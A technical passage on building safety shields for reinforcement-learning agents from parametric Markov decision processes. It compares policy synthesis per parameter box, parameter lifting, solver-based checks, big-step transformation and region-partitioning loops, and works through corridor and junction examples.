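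Arming and colleagues call a policy dominant if it is best for every parameter value. This variant of the labyrinth has no dominant policy. In their other variant, a robot beside a wall slips less often, because a slip towards the wall counts as a successful move. Going east and then north is dominant in that variant. A dominant policy makes the parametric shield much simpler, because that policy's solution functions give the lowest risks for the whole parameter space.

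For a known parameter value, software can use value iteration instead of going through the policies. Value iteration compares the actions one state at a time, which in the 10 × 10 grid means 400 risks per round. This works because any two numbers can be compared directly. If the risks are formulas, the result of a comparison can depend on p. For example, p²/(1 − p + p²) is smaller than 0.05 for some values of p but not for others. The algorithm would have to continue separately for each case, and the cases can multiply from state to state.

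One can avoid these cases by turning the choices themselves into parameters. If the robot in s goes short with probability w and long otherwise, its risk is

$$\frac{w\,p^2 + 0.05\,(1-w)}{1 - w\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

Setting w to 1 or 0 gives the two deterministic policies, so one formula covers both. But every state with a choice adds at least one parameter, and formulas can grow quickly with the number of parameters, as the previous section showed. Ernst Moritz Hahn, who co-developed PARAM, used this approach in earlier work with colleagues, and they found that the number of choices limited it.

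The known complexity guarantees are also weaker for models with choices (MDPs) than for Markov chains. Jansen and colleagues report that when the number of parameters is not fixed, finding parameter values that meet a bound is as hard for MDPs as for chains. When the number is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for chains, but whether the same holds for MDPs was still open when their survey appeared in 2022.

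A limit on the number of steps increases the number of policies further, because the safest action can depend on how many steps remain. In the corridor at p = 0.21, a robot in s with two steps left should choose "short". It then falls only if it slips twice, with probability 0.044. With four steps left, the risk of "short" rises to 0.051, so "long" is safer. Over 100 steps the robot can face this choice up to 50 times, so a corridor with one real decision has 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵.

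Most policies may never be the safest for any parameter values. If the robot has to pass through ten copies of the corridor in a row, it has 1,024 policies. When all ten corridors share the same slip probability p, only two of these policies are ever needed: always short for small p, and always long for large p. When each corridor has its own slip probability, each of the 1,024 policies is the safest somewhere, because the robot should go short in exactly those corridors whose slip probability is below 0.205. The number of policies needed, like the size of the formulas, therefore depends heavily on whether the model shares its parameters.

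### One policy for each box

Hahn, Han and Zhang (2011), in *Synthesis for PCTL in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, compute only policies that are optimal somewhere. (PCTL is a logic for specifications that involve probabilities.) Their algorithm begins with the whole parameter space as a single box. For a shield it would work like this:

1. Take the largest unsettled box and insert the parameter values at its centre. This gives an ordinary MDP, for which standard software finds the safest policy.
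2. Compute the solution functions of this policy for all states.
3. For every state and action, form the risk of taking the action once and following the policy afterwards. Check that this is never lower than the risk of following the policy from the start, for any parameter value in the box.
4. If all these checks succeed, the policy is the safest one throughout the box. Compare the risks with the threshold, again for all values in the box.
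5. If a check fails or gives no answer, cut the box into smaller ones. Stop when the unsettled boxes make up less than a chosen share of the parameter space.

The third step makes it unnecessary to compare the policy with every other policy. If no single change of action lowers the risk at a given parameter value, no other policy does better there, so the number of checks is the sum of the action counts rather than their product. Once the policy is shown to be optimal, the risks computed in this step are the ones that the shield compares with λ.

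In Hahn and colleagues' logic, a specification has to hold under all policies, whereas a shield depends on whether some policy keeps the risk low enough. The logic can still be used for shields, because "some policy has a risk of at most λ" is the negation of "every policy has a risk above λ".

In the corridor example, "short" is the safest action at 0.15, the centre of the box from 0.1 to 0.2. The risk of always going short stays below 0.05 throughout the box, reaching only 0.048 at p = 0.2, so the checks succeed. In the box from 0.2 to 0.3, "long" is the safest action at the centre. But at p = 0.2, going short once and long afterwards also has a risk of 0.048, below 0.05, so the check fails and the algorithm cuts the box. After every further cut, one small box still contains the point where the safest policy changes, and the algorithm can't resolve that box.

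Hahn and colleagues observed the same effect in their case study, a protocol in which two processes share a counter. Each process i lowers the counter with probability pᵢ and raises it otherwise, and votes once the counter has moved far enough in either direction. A policy decides which process goes next. The policy that minimizes the probability that both vote for the second option changes where p₁ = p₂, and a diagonal row of boxes remained undecided, even where the answer was the same on both sides. For the expected number of steps until both have voted, eight policies were optimal in different parts of the parameter space.

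For a shield, many of these boxes need not stay undecided. Around p = 0.205, the shield allows "short" whichever policy is safest. Proving this does not require finding the safest policy, because the risk under any policy is an upper bound on the lowest risk. In the box from 0.2 to 0.225, going short once and long afterwards has a risk of at most 0.06, well below 0.1, so the shield can allow "short" throughout the box. Blocking an action is harder to justify because it requires showing that no policy brings the action's risk down to the threshold. A box in which the safest policy changes is therefore a problem only if the shield might have to block an action there.

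The method was demanding in Hahn and colleagues' experiments. On a laptop, computing the minimal probabilities took 4.7 seconds for a version of the protocol with 272 states and 273 seconds for one with 912, with up to 5% of the parameter space left undecided. Computing the expected number of steps took 4,610 seconds for 400 states and did not finish within 90 minutes for 528.

The results obtained in these times are also not guaranteed to be correct. Each check must determine whether an inequality between solution functions holds at every point of a box, and exact solvers failed to do this for a single box within several minutes. Hahn and colleagues therefore evaluated the functions at the corners of each box and at some random points inside it. This can miss a violation between those points, so a shield built this way could allow an action that is too dangerous. In 2016, Tim Quatmann and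 colleagues presented what they called the first sound and feasible technique for parameter synthesis in MDPs in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*.

However, for parametric models, PRISM still returns a mapping from boxes of parameter values to functions. A shield in this format would store a risk function for each state and action in each box. A learner could then look up the box containing its estimate and evaluate the functions there. Unlike a table of decisions, the shield would still work if the threshold changed.

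A learner could also start from its parameter estimate. Hahn and colleagues describe earlier work by Fribourg and André, who compute an optimal policy for one parameter value and then determine which other values it stays optimal for. The learner could keep using that policy's formulas while its estimates remained among those values, and would not have to compute anything for values it never estimates.

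### One policy for a whole region

So far, the parametric shield has received an exact value for each parameter. A learner rarely knows the exact value. At best, its data show that the true value lies in some region, and the shield has to work for the region as a whole. Two statements about such a region are easy to confuse:

$$\text{for every } u \text{ in the region there is a policy with a risk of at most } \lambda,$$

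$$\text{there is a policy with a risk of at most } \lambda \text{ for every } u \text{ in the region.}$$

The lower statement implies the upper one, but the converse fails. Suppose the robot stands at a junction with two actions, left with risk p and right with risk 1 − p. The risk threshold is 0.5, and p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Left is safe up to p = 0.5 and right is safe from there on, so every value in the region has a safe action. But left has a risk of 0.6 at p = 0.6, and right has the same risk at p = 0.4, so neither action is safe for the whole region.

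Junges and colleagues call a policy robust if it meets the specification for every parameter value in a region. They point out that robust policies for two regions do not guarantee one for their union. At the junction, "left" is robust from 0.4 to 0.5 and "right" from 0.5 to 0.6, but no deterministic policy is robust from 0.4 to 0.6. This matters for a shield that stores one policy per box. If the learner's region lies inside one box, a stored policy that keeps the risk within the threshold throughout that box is robust for the region. If the region overlaps two boxes, it may have no robust policy, even if each box has one.

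Deterministic policies without memory are enough for a known parameter value, but may not be enough for a region. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the junction has a risk of p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 for every p, so the coin toss is robust where both fixed choices fail. Junges and colleagues also note that robust policies may need memory. Memory can help because past transitions contain evidence about the parameters. If the robot had first crossed harmless ground where it also slips with probability p, it could count its slips and choose accordingly.

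The labyrinth shows a further complication. Suppose t lies between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Policy | Risk at t = 0.4 | Risk at t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| east, then north | 0.526 | 0.789 |
| east, then west | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| north, then north | 0.714 | 0.625 |
| north, then west | 0.789 | 0.526 |

Each risk only rises or only falls with t, so the larger number in each row is the worst case for the region. With a threshold of 0.75, only "east, then west" and "north, then north" are robust. Neither is the safest policy for any known t except 0.5, where all four are tied. The algorithm of Hahn and colleagues keeps only policies that are optimal for some parameter values, so it could discard every policy that is robust for the region.

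When the true value of p is known only to lie in a region, a shield needs a robust policy. Suppose that one step before the junction the robot can either enter it or turn back at no risk. A shield that considers each value of p separately allows the robot to enter, because the risk is at most 0.5 for every p in the region. This calculation assumes that the robot will pick the right action at the junction. But the robot won't know which action is right, and if it must commit to left or right, the risk may be 0.6. The shield would then have to block both actions at the junction after letting the robot enter. If the shield instead requires one deterministic policy that is safe for the whole region, it blocks "enter".

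Considering each value of p separately would be justified if the robot were sure to learn p accurately enough before reaching the junction. A learner can't normally count on that, because the data may arrive too late or come only from taking the dangerous actions.

The distinction makes no difference in the corridor, because the risk of "short" rises with p. The worst case is therefore always the upper end of the region, and the policy that is safest there is robust. Using a region instead of a point estimate can still change the shield's decision. After 2,000 episodes the estimate of p was 0.269, and the shield allowed "short". If we knew only that p lay between 0.2 and 0.35, the shield would have to block "short", because its risk at p = 0.35 is 0.134.

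Some work on parametric MDPs addresses a different problem. *Synthesis in pMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) looks for one parameter value at which every policy meets the specification. This is useful to an engineer who can set the parameters, for example by choosing a more reliable component, but a learning agent can't set parameters such as how slippery the floor is.

Junges and colleagues come closer to what a shield needs, although they aim to show only that every parameter value in a region has a safe policy. Their method searches for one policy that is safe for all the values, which is easier to check but can fail even when each value has a safe policy of its own. They count this as a source of approximation error, but a shield that has to act before the parameters are known needs a single policy anyway.

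## Can a whole region be checked without a formula?

A learner that knows only a region of possible parameter values just needs to know whether the highest risk in that region stays within the threshold. Parameter lifting, which Quatmann and colleagues introduced in 2016, can check this without a solution function. It replaces the parametric model with an ordinary one that standard software can solve and whose highest risk is at least as high. This can overestimate the risk, because the ordinary model lets the same parameter take different values in different states.

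### Replacing parameters with choices

Quatmann and colleagues explain the method using the same chain that showed earlier where common factors come from. State s₀ leads to s₁ with probability p and to s₂ otherwise. State s₁ leads to s₂ with probability q and otherwise to the target, which here is the unsafe state. State s₂ leads to s₁ with probability q and otherwise to a dead end. The region to check has p between 0.1 and 0.8 and q between 0.4 and 0.7.

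The worst value of p is 0.8, because the target is easier to reach from s₁ than from s₂. The worst value of q is harder to find, because a low q makes the target more likely to be reached from s₁, while a high q makes it more likely to be reached from s₂, where the alternative is the dead end. Finding the worst q requires comparing these two effects, and a large model may have thousands of such effects.

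Lifting avoids the weighing:

1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there. The parameter q becomes q₁ at s₁ and q₂ at s₂, and each copy can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7.
2. Keep only the two ends of each copy's range.
3. Turn the ends into actions. In s₁, one action now leads to s₂ with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.7.
4. Solve the result, which is an MDP without parameters, for the highest and the lowest probability of reaching the target.

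With lifting, the highest probability is 47/60, or about 0.783, at p = 0.8, q₁ = 0.4 and q₂ = 0.7. Lifting therefore proves that the probability never exceeds 0.8 in this region. It can't prove the same for 0.7, although the true maximum is only about 0.629, which the chain's solution function, (p + q − pq)/(1 + q), gives at p = 0.8 and q = 0.4.

The second step needs a justification, since the worst value of a copy might lie between the ends. Fix all copies except the one at some state x. Let A be the probability that the system, starting in x, reaches an unsafe state without returning to x, and let B be the probability that it returns to x first. Then

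$$r(x) = A + B\,r(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x) = \frac{A}{1-B}.$$

If the transition probabilities at x are linear in the copy, so are A and B. r(x) is then a fraction of two linear functions, so it either only rises or only falls over the copy's whole range and is highest at one end. The risk from any other state depends on the copy only through r(x), so it is highest at the same end. Repeating this for each copy in turn moves every copy to an end of its range without lowering the risk.

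The argument still works if several parameters occur in one state, as long as the expressions are linear in each parameter separately, so they may contain pq but not p². The state then needs one action for each corner of the box, or 2ᵏ actions for k parameters. Quatmann and colleagues report that all the benchmark models on PARAM's website have this form. Junges and colleagues later extended the proof to fractions such as p/(p + q) and q/(p + q), where the probabilities of all transitions from a state share a denominator. Such fractions arise when two events happen at unknown rates and the model records which comes first.

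The region must be a box that includes its boundary, so that a highest risk exists. All values in it must give proper probabilities and be graph-preserving. This rules out any box in which a slip probability can be exactly zero, although such a box might well suit a learner that has not yet seen a slip.

### Why the bound is safe

Lifting only adds possibilities. Every real parameter value corresponds to a case in which all copies happen to agree, and the lifted model includes that case along with many in which they don't. For a region R, with r_u the risk at parameter values u, this gives

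$$\text{lifted minimum} \;\le\; \min_{u\in R} r_u \;\le\; \max_{u\in R} r_u \;\le\; \text{lifted maximum}.$$

If the lifted maximum is at most λ, the risk is acceptable throughout the region. If the lifted minimum is above λ, the risk is too high throughout the region. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, either because the risk is acceptable for some parameter values in the region and too high for others, or because the bounds are too loose. Testing a few values can reveal a mixed region, but it can't prove that a region isn't mixed.

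The proof assumes that the software solves the lifted model correctly. Quatmann and colleagues used value iteration with a precision of 10⁻⁶ and acknowledged that numerical instability is a known problem of such methods. A shield meant to provide a guarantee would need one of the refined versions of value iteration.

Even so, lifting is more reliable than Hahn and colleagues' method of checking formulas at a few sample points. Quatmann and colleagues tried PRISM's implementation of that method in 30 configurations, and the fastest configuration gave a wrong answer on all four versions of a consensus protocol.

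### With actions, the lifted model is a game

A shield needs lifting for models in which an agent also makes choices. Quatmann and colleagues insert an intermediate state after each action. The agent picks the action, and a second player, called nature, then picks a corner of the box. The lifted model is now a two-player game. For a shield, the agent tries to keep the risk low and nature tries to make it high, so the bound W satisfies

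$$W(x) = \min_a \max_c \sum_y P_c(x,a,y)\,W(y),$$

where c runs over the corners and W is 1 in unsafe states. As with V, the smallest solution counts. The maximum on the right, for a single action, bounds that action's risk, and the shield allows the action if the bound is at most λ. Solving the game once produces bounds for all states and actions together, whereas the formula approach needs a function for each.

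In the corridor with p between 0.2 and 0.35, nature chooses 0.35 at the edge, so the bound there is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.3825. If the robot goes short, nature also chooses 0.35 at s, so the bound for "short" is 0.35 × 0.3825, or about 0.134. This is exactly the risk at p = 0.35. Lifting loses nothing here because a larger p is worse in both states. At s, it makes the robot more likely to reach the edge instead of the goal, and at the edge, more likely to fall instead of returning to s. Nature therefore chooses 0.35 for both copies of p, and a single p can also take that value.

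The agent's best moves in the game also form the single policy for the whole region required in the previous section. Since nature may choose any corner, this policy's risk is at most W for every parameter value in the region. At the junction where "left" has risk p and "right" has risk 1 − p, the game gives both actions a bound of 0.6 for p between 0.4 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the shield would rightly stop a robot that has to commit to one side from entering.

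It would also stop a robot that tosses a coin at the junction, although the coin toss has a risk of only 0.5 for every p. In the game, nature picks p after the toss, choosing 0.6 if the result is "left" and 0.4 if it is "right". Policies that rely on randomness or memory for safety can therefore look more dangerous than they are.

Proving that a shield must block an action takes a different calculation, in which both players try to minimize the risk. If the lowest risk still exceeds λ, no policy makes the action safe for any value in the region. Because the players share a goal, the game turns back into an MDP, and solving it is no harder than usual.

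### How much lifting loses

The corridor is a favourable case. Suppose instead that a robot on a ledge slips onto a lower shelf with probability p. On the shelf, it slips back against the wall to safety with the same probability p, and otherwise falls. The risk of falling is p(1 − p). For p between 0.4 and 0.6, this peaks at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Lifting uses p = 0.6 on the ledge and p = 0.4 on the shelf, which gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36.

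The copies can differ less in a smaller region, which tightens the bound. If the region is split at 0.5, the bound is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30 for the left half and 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30 for the right half, so two regions are enough to settle a threshold of 0.3. A threshold of 0.26 takes twelve regions if each undecided region is cut in half. No number of cuts can settle a threshold of exactly 0.25, because every region that touches p = 0.5 has a bound above 0.25.

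Quatmann and colleagues measured this loss by dividing the parameter space of several models into 625 equal boxes and checking each one once by lifting. Where this gave no answer, they computed the exact result at the corners of the box. If some corners met the specification and others didn't, no method could have classified the whole box as meeting or violating it.

| Model | Parameters | States | Safe | Unsafe | Mixed | Unknown | Total time |
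|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds protocol | 2 | 104,512 | 54.4% | 41.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 44 s |
| NAND multiplexing | 2 | 35,112 | 21.4% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 21 s |
| Consensus protocol, with actions | 4 | 22,656 | 2.6% | 87.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 357 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, with actions | 4 | 379 | 44.0% | 15.4% | 35.4% | 5.3% | 2 s |

Loose bounds can explain only the "unknown" boxes, at most about 5% in these models. Most of the undecided boxes were too large, particularly with four parameters, where dividing the region into 625 boxes gives only five per side. The checks were also fast for 2016, averaging about 0.03 seconds per box for a NAND model with 35,112 states.

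Results for a shield may be somewhat worse than these. Each box needed a verdict only for the starting state, while a shield compares a bound with λ for every state and action, and a single badly placed shelf is enough to loosen some of these bounds. The vehicle model, with only 379 states, had the largest unknown share of the four.

### Asking a solver instead

The dependencies survive if a solver works on the equations directly. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Junges and colleagues give it the equations for the risk, the limits of the region, and the opposite of what they want to prove. For the robot on the shelf and a threshold of 0.25, with y as the risk from the shelf, the constraints are

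$$x = p\,y, \qquad y = 1-p, \qquad 0.4 \le p \le 0.6, \qquad x > 0.25.$$

These constraints have no solution, because p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². This proves that the threshold holds, which lifting could not settle, and the proof does not require cutting the region into smaller boxes. When constraints of this kind do have a solution, it includes a parameter value that violates the threshold, which is more informative than an undecided box.

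The constraints contain one unknown for every state and one for every parameter, and they multiply these unknowns together. Junges and colleagues warn that the number of unknowns soon becomes too large for solvers. Substituting the solution function removes the unknowns for the states, but requires computing that function first.

For a model with actions, shielding requires checking whether some policy is safe. The encoding limits the risk at a state to at most the risk of each action, so that it can't exceed the risk of the safest one. In the corridor, this gives the constraints r(s) ≤ p r(e) and r(s) ≤ 0.05. If the constraints have no solution with a risk above λ, every parameter value has a safe policy.

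But the policy may differ from one value to another. At the junction, no x greater than 0.5 is at most both p and 1 − p, so the region from 0.4 to 0.6 passes, although neither fixed choice is robust. When the model has actions, the exact method therefore checks a weaker property than lifting does. A learner would have to fix one policy first and then have the solver check the resulting chain.

Solver-based checking is also slow. In 2016, Quatmann and colleagues tried it on Markov chains, with a simple rule for choosing regions and a one-hour limit. Some regions took so long that the solver classified less than 95% of the parameter space on every benchmark. Solvers might still be worth trying on small models, or on a few boxes that lifting leaves undecided near the threshold.

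### Merging steps before lifting

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of the dependencies by changing the chain before lifting it. Its "big-step transformation" looks for a state from which the system takes several transitions that depend on the same parameter, and replaces this stretch with direct transitions, called shortcuts, to the states where the stretch ends. The probability of a shortcut is the sum of the probabilities of all paths through the stretch to that end state, and is a polynomial in the one parameter.

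For the robot on the shelf, the shortcut leads directly from the ledge to the fall with probability p(1 − p). Both occurrences of p are now in one expression, which ranges from 0.24 to 0.25 for p between 0.4 and 0.6, so one box is enough even for a threshold of 0.25.

Heck and colleagues use a similar example in which the risk is p(1 − p)q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175, but without the transformation the bound is 0.294. Proving that the risk is below 0.2 then requires checking at least six boxes, instead of one with the transformation.

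The stretch may also contain constant transitions. If a coin toss sends the robot to the left or right of the junction, the risk is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, so the shortcut has a probability of exactly one half. Lifting gets 0.6 because it treats the two sides separately.

The full procedure repeats three steps:

1. Find a state and a parameter with such a stretch. The stretch must not contain a loop or depend on any other parameter.
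2. Replace it with shortcuts.
3. Group shortcuts that have a common factor. If a state now leads to two others with probabilities 0.3p and 0.7p, a new state in between receives the whole probability p and divides it in the constant ratio 3 to 7.

After grouping, the lifted model can no longer use a low p for one of the two transitions and a high p for the other. The new state can also start another stretch, over a different parameter. The procedure never changes the order of parameters along a path, because reordering them can loosen bounds. Heck and colleagues prove that, with this restriction, the transformation never loosens a bound.

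Shortcuts that spanned the whole chain would be its solution function, with the size problems described earlier. Limiting shortcuts to short stretches with a single parameter is a compromise between lifting and computing a formula.

The shortcuts no longer satisfy the conditions of the original method, because p(1 − p) contains p². Heck and colleagues therefore replace each transition probability with an interval from its lowest to its highest value in the box, and allow any probabilities that lie within these intervals and add up to one. If the resulting bound is inconclusive, the algorithm cuts the box into smaller ones and starts again with narrower intervals. It may also test single values to look for a violation. The loop ends unless the highest risk exactly equals the threshold.

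Using intervals also removes other restrictions. Suppose the robot always goes short and p may be anything from 0 to 1. Nature can then choose p = 1 at s and p = 0 at the edge. The robot goes back and forth between the two forever, and the equations for the risk no longer have a unique solution. Heck and colleagues merge such a group of states into one and add a transition that represents never leaving it. This would let a learner use a region that includes zero. Their method also accepts parameters that can only be 0 or 1, which can express uncertainty about whether a transition exists.

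Intervals are particularly useful when one state has many parameters. In a test with 22 parameters, the original method took 126 seconds, and with 23 it ran out of memory because it needs an action for every corner. The interval version took less than a second even with 31 parameters. But on models that both methods can handle, the interval version took 1.46 times as long on average.

### How much merging helps

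For their main experiment, Heck and colleagues first let an optimization method search each region for its worst parameter value. The task was then to prove that no value in the region is worse than this by more than a small margin. With a margin of 10⁻⁵, the transformation had very uneven effects:

| Model | Parameters | Range of each parameter | Boxes without / with merging | Time without / with merging |
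|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 18 | 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 2,288,977 / 1 | 256 s / 0.02 s |
| NRP | 100 | 0.1 to 0.9 | out of memory / 1 | out of memory / 1.0 s |
| NAND, K = 10, N = 5 | 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 97,753 / 57 | 101 s / 20 s |
| NAND, K = 25, N = 5 | 2 | 0 to 0.8 | 289 / 69 | 2.2 s / 519 s |
| Herman, N = 9 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 54,551 / 18,971 | 302 s / 117 s |

The largest gains come from the refuel and NRP models. In both, agents can't fully observe their surroundings, and the parameters are the probabilities of the agents' own random choices. Whether a model with unknown slip probabilities benefits as much depends on how often the same parameter recurs within a few steps. The error probabilities in NAND multiplexing are closer to what a learner has to estimate. For that model, the transformation always reduced the number of boxes to check, but it produced polynomials with hundreds of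 terms, and handling them sometimes took far longer than checking the extra boxes.

Heck and colleagues write that merging never increases the number of boxes, but their detailed results contain small exceptions. For example, merging raised the number from 15,697 to 15,817 on one grid model. Several file-transfer instances with four parameters failed both with and without merging.

The margin of 10⁻⁵ is also much stricter than most shield tests need, because an action's risk will often be well above or below λ. With a margin of about a tenth, the Herman instance in the table needed only 51 boxes without merging and 23 with it, and both versions took about 1.5 seconds. Merging should therefore matter most for states whose risk is close to λ.

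Heck and colleagues define the transformation only for chains, which further limits its use for shields. A shortcut can't simply skip a state in which the agent has a choice. One could first use the lifted game to find a policy and then apply the transformation to the resulting chain. But a shortcut tightens the bound for the state where it starts, not for the states it skips, and a shield needs bounds for those too.

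### If the risk only rises

A region doesn't need to be cut if the risk is known to be monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as a parameter increases. Heck and colleagues credit this approach to *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) and *Finding Provably Optimal Markov Chains* (2021), both by Jip Spel, Sebastian Junges and Joost-Pieter Katoen. The 2021 paper uses monotonicity to avoid unnecessary cuts.

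Whether the risk rises with p can be read off its derivative. For a chain in which p occurs only in pairs p and 1 − p, it is

$$\frac{dr(s_0)}{dp} = \sum_x N(x)\,\bigl(r(x_p) - r(x_{1-p})\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the states x in which p occurs. N(x) is the expected number of visits to x, and x_p and x₁₋ₚ are the states that follow with probability p and 1 − p. If the p-successor is at least as dangerous as the other one in every such state, no term is negative and the risk can't fall as p grows. Lifting can help to establish this, since it provides bounds on the risk from each state.

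In the corridor, every term is positive. For the robot on the shelf, the ledge contributes 1 − p and the shelf contributes −p, so the terms have opposite signs. After a cut at 0.5, bounds on the two terms are enough to show that the risk only rises in the left half and only falls in the right half, so it is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. One cut and a monotonicity check can therefore decide the threshold, which lifting alone can't do with any number of cuts.

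The simplest case for a shield is a model in which the risk of every policy rises with every parameter. For a learner that knows only that the parameters lie in a given box, the right shield is then the ordinary one computed at the box's upper corner, so there is no need to solve a game or split the box. If only some parameters behave this way, the software can fix those at their worst-case values and lift the rest, which leaves fewer dimensions along which to split the box.

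## How is the parameter space partitioned, and can the result serve as a shield?

Parameter lifting checks one box at a time. Filling a table requires many boxes that together cover most of the parameter space, with a proof for each. Dehnert and colleagues built a loop for this into PROPhESY, which at first could handle at most two parameters. Junges and colleagues later extended it to more parameters and to models with actions.

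A box is accepting if every parameter value in it meets the specification, and rejecting if every value violates it. The loop looks for such boxes as follows:

1. Pick some parameter values as samples, and solve the ordinary model at each of them.
2. Propose a box in which all samples agree.
3. Try to prove that the whole box is accepting or rejecting, using lifting or a solver.
4. If the proof succeeds, add the box to the table. If it fails, split the box and put the pieces back in the queue. If a solver has found a counterexample, keep it as a new sample.
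5. Continue with the largest box in the queue until the coverage, the share of the parameter space with a proven verdict, reaches a target such as 95%.

Sampling avoids proof attempts that would fail. If a box contains both an accepted and a rejected sample, neither verdict can hold for the whole box, so the software can split it immediately. The software places new samples between an accepted and a rejected one because the boundary must pass between them.

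The loop rarely finishes by itself, but a user can stop it at any time, and everything it has proved so far remains valid. If it always takes the largest box first, coverage approaches 100%.

Any sound method can supply the proofs in step 3. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses the same loop with a different kind of proof, a function on the states whose expected value never rises along a run. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) shows that the loop also works for systems in which events happen after random waiting times. The method cuts time into small steps, applies lifting to the resulting parametric MDP, and adds the resulting error to the bounds.

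### Five cuts in the corridor

For the action "short" in the corridor, with λ = 0.1, the simplest version of the loop halves every undecided box. Lifting is exact in the corridor, and each cut settles one half and leaves the other undecided:

| Cut at | Half that is settled | Risk of "short" in it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | at least 0.263 | block |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | at most 0.072 | allow |
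| 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 | at least 0.152 | block |
| 0.3125 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | at least 0.108 | block |
| 0.28125 | 0.25 to 0.28125 | at most 0.089 | allow |

After 11 boxes have been checked, only the box from 0.28125 to 0.3125 remains undecided, so the coverage is about 97%. The true boundary, at 0.299, lies inside this box. Each further cut halves the undecided part and adds two checks.

The first box can't run from 0 to 1, because the endpoints are not graph-preserving. The software would start with a box such as 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁶, which makes almost no difference to the coverage. A learner that has never seen a slip needs some reason to exclude the smallest values, and one way is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption when the graph is unknown, and in the corridor it would justify the first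 box's lower bound.

### Where to cut

Halving doesn't use the samples to decide where to cut, so it may need many more cuts than necessary. With growing rectangles, the software starts from a corner of the parameter space and takes the largest box from there that contains only accepted or only rejected samples.

Suppose the software has sampled the corridor at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The shield allows "short" at the first two values and blocks it at the others. A cautious version of the method ends each box at the last sample that agrees, so it proposes boxes from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.3 to 1. Both proofs succeed, so two checks cover 90% of the range. Halving covers 87.5% after seven checks, but it doesn't require solving the model at nine samples first. A bolder version extends the left box to the first sample that disagrees, at 0.3, and the proof fails because the risk of "short" there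 is 0.1005.

Large boxes generally fail more often, because the bounds are too loose or the solver runs out of time. Growing rectangles also need a fallback for areas that touch no corner. For example, the risk for the robot on the shelf is p(1 − p), which exceeds a threshold of 0.2 only when p is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A rejecting box can never grow from either end of the range, so the software has to split the range first.

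In experiments by Junges and colleagues, growing rectangles were faster on Herman's protocol. On a NAND model, they made the solver-based methods much faster with a threshold of 0.1 but gave no advantage with a threshold of 0.3. Dehnert and colleagues had also found that the better choice depends on the model.

### Coverage after one hour

Junges and colleagues ran the loop for an hour on each model, with three ways of checking a box: lifting, a solver that works on the solution function, and a solver that works directly on the equations for all states.

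| Model | Parameters | States | Lifting | Solver with formula | Solver with equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND, K = 2, N = 2 | 2 | 178 | 99% | 98% | 28% |
| NAND, K = 5, N = 30 | 2 | 1,697,732 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| File transfer, with actions | 2 | 40,721 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Herman, N = 5 | 1 | 33 | 66% | 99% | 99% |
| Herman, N = 9 | 1 | 513 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Network, smallest | 8 | 52 | 12% | 32% | 0% |

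Lifting handles the largest NAND model well, reaching 50% coverage after 54 seconds and 90% after 254 seconds. But it only reached 98% after 1,861 seconds, so going from 90% to 98% took more than six times as long as reaching 90%.

On Herman's protocol with five processes, lifting covered 64% of the parameter space within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of the hour. Lifting ignores the fact that every process passes on its token with the same probability. Both solver-based methods covered 99% within 15 seconds. With nine processes, however, they covered none of the space within the hour, so they only make up for lifting's weakness on small models.

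A table falls furthest short of a formula on the network model. The software computes this model's solution function, which has 23 terms in the numerator, in less than a hundredth of a second, and a learner could evaluate it at any estimate without a table. But no method could divide even a third of the parameter space into boxes.

The file-transfer protocol is the only model in the experiment with actions. Its specification limits the risk under the most dangerous policy, whereas a shield depends on the risk under the safest one. The result is encouraging for shields, but the experiment does not test them directly.

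Junges and colleagues make the verdicts more reliable than in the first version of lifting by using fast approximate arithmetic to find boxes that look accepting or rejecting, then confirming each verdict with exact fractions. They also build the lifted model only once and insert new numbers for each box, since the model's graph stays the same.

Coverage is an imperfect measure of how useful a table is to a learner, because it counts all parts of the parameter space equally. In the corridor, the first cut provides half of the coverage by settling all slip probabilities above 0.5, but few engineers would deploy a robot where slipping is that likely. On one NAND model, lifting reached 99% coverage within a second, mainly because the boundary lay in a corner of the parameter space. A table with 99% coverage may still be undecided where the learner's estimate falls, so it makes sense to start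 with a box of plausible values rather than the whole space.

### Why parameters cost more than states

Adding states slows each check, and adding parameters multiplies the number of checks. Of two NAND models with similar accepting areas, the larger had 48 times as many states (1.7 million versus 35,112) and took 33 times as long to reach 98% coverage.

To see what a second parameter does, let the corridor have separate slip probabilities pₛ at the start and pₑ at the edge. The decision on "short" now changes along the curve

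$$p_s\,(0.05 + 0.95\,p_e) = 0.1.$$

Each cut halves a box along both axes, giving four pieces. After five rounds, the smallest boxes have the same width as before, 1/32 per axis, but 59 of them are undecided instead of one. The loop has checked 225 boxes instead of 11, and the coverage is 94% instead of 97%.

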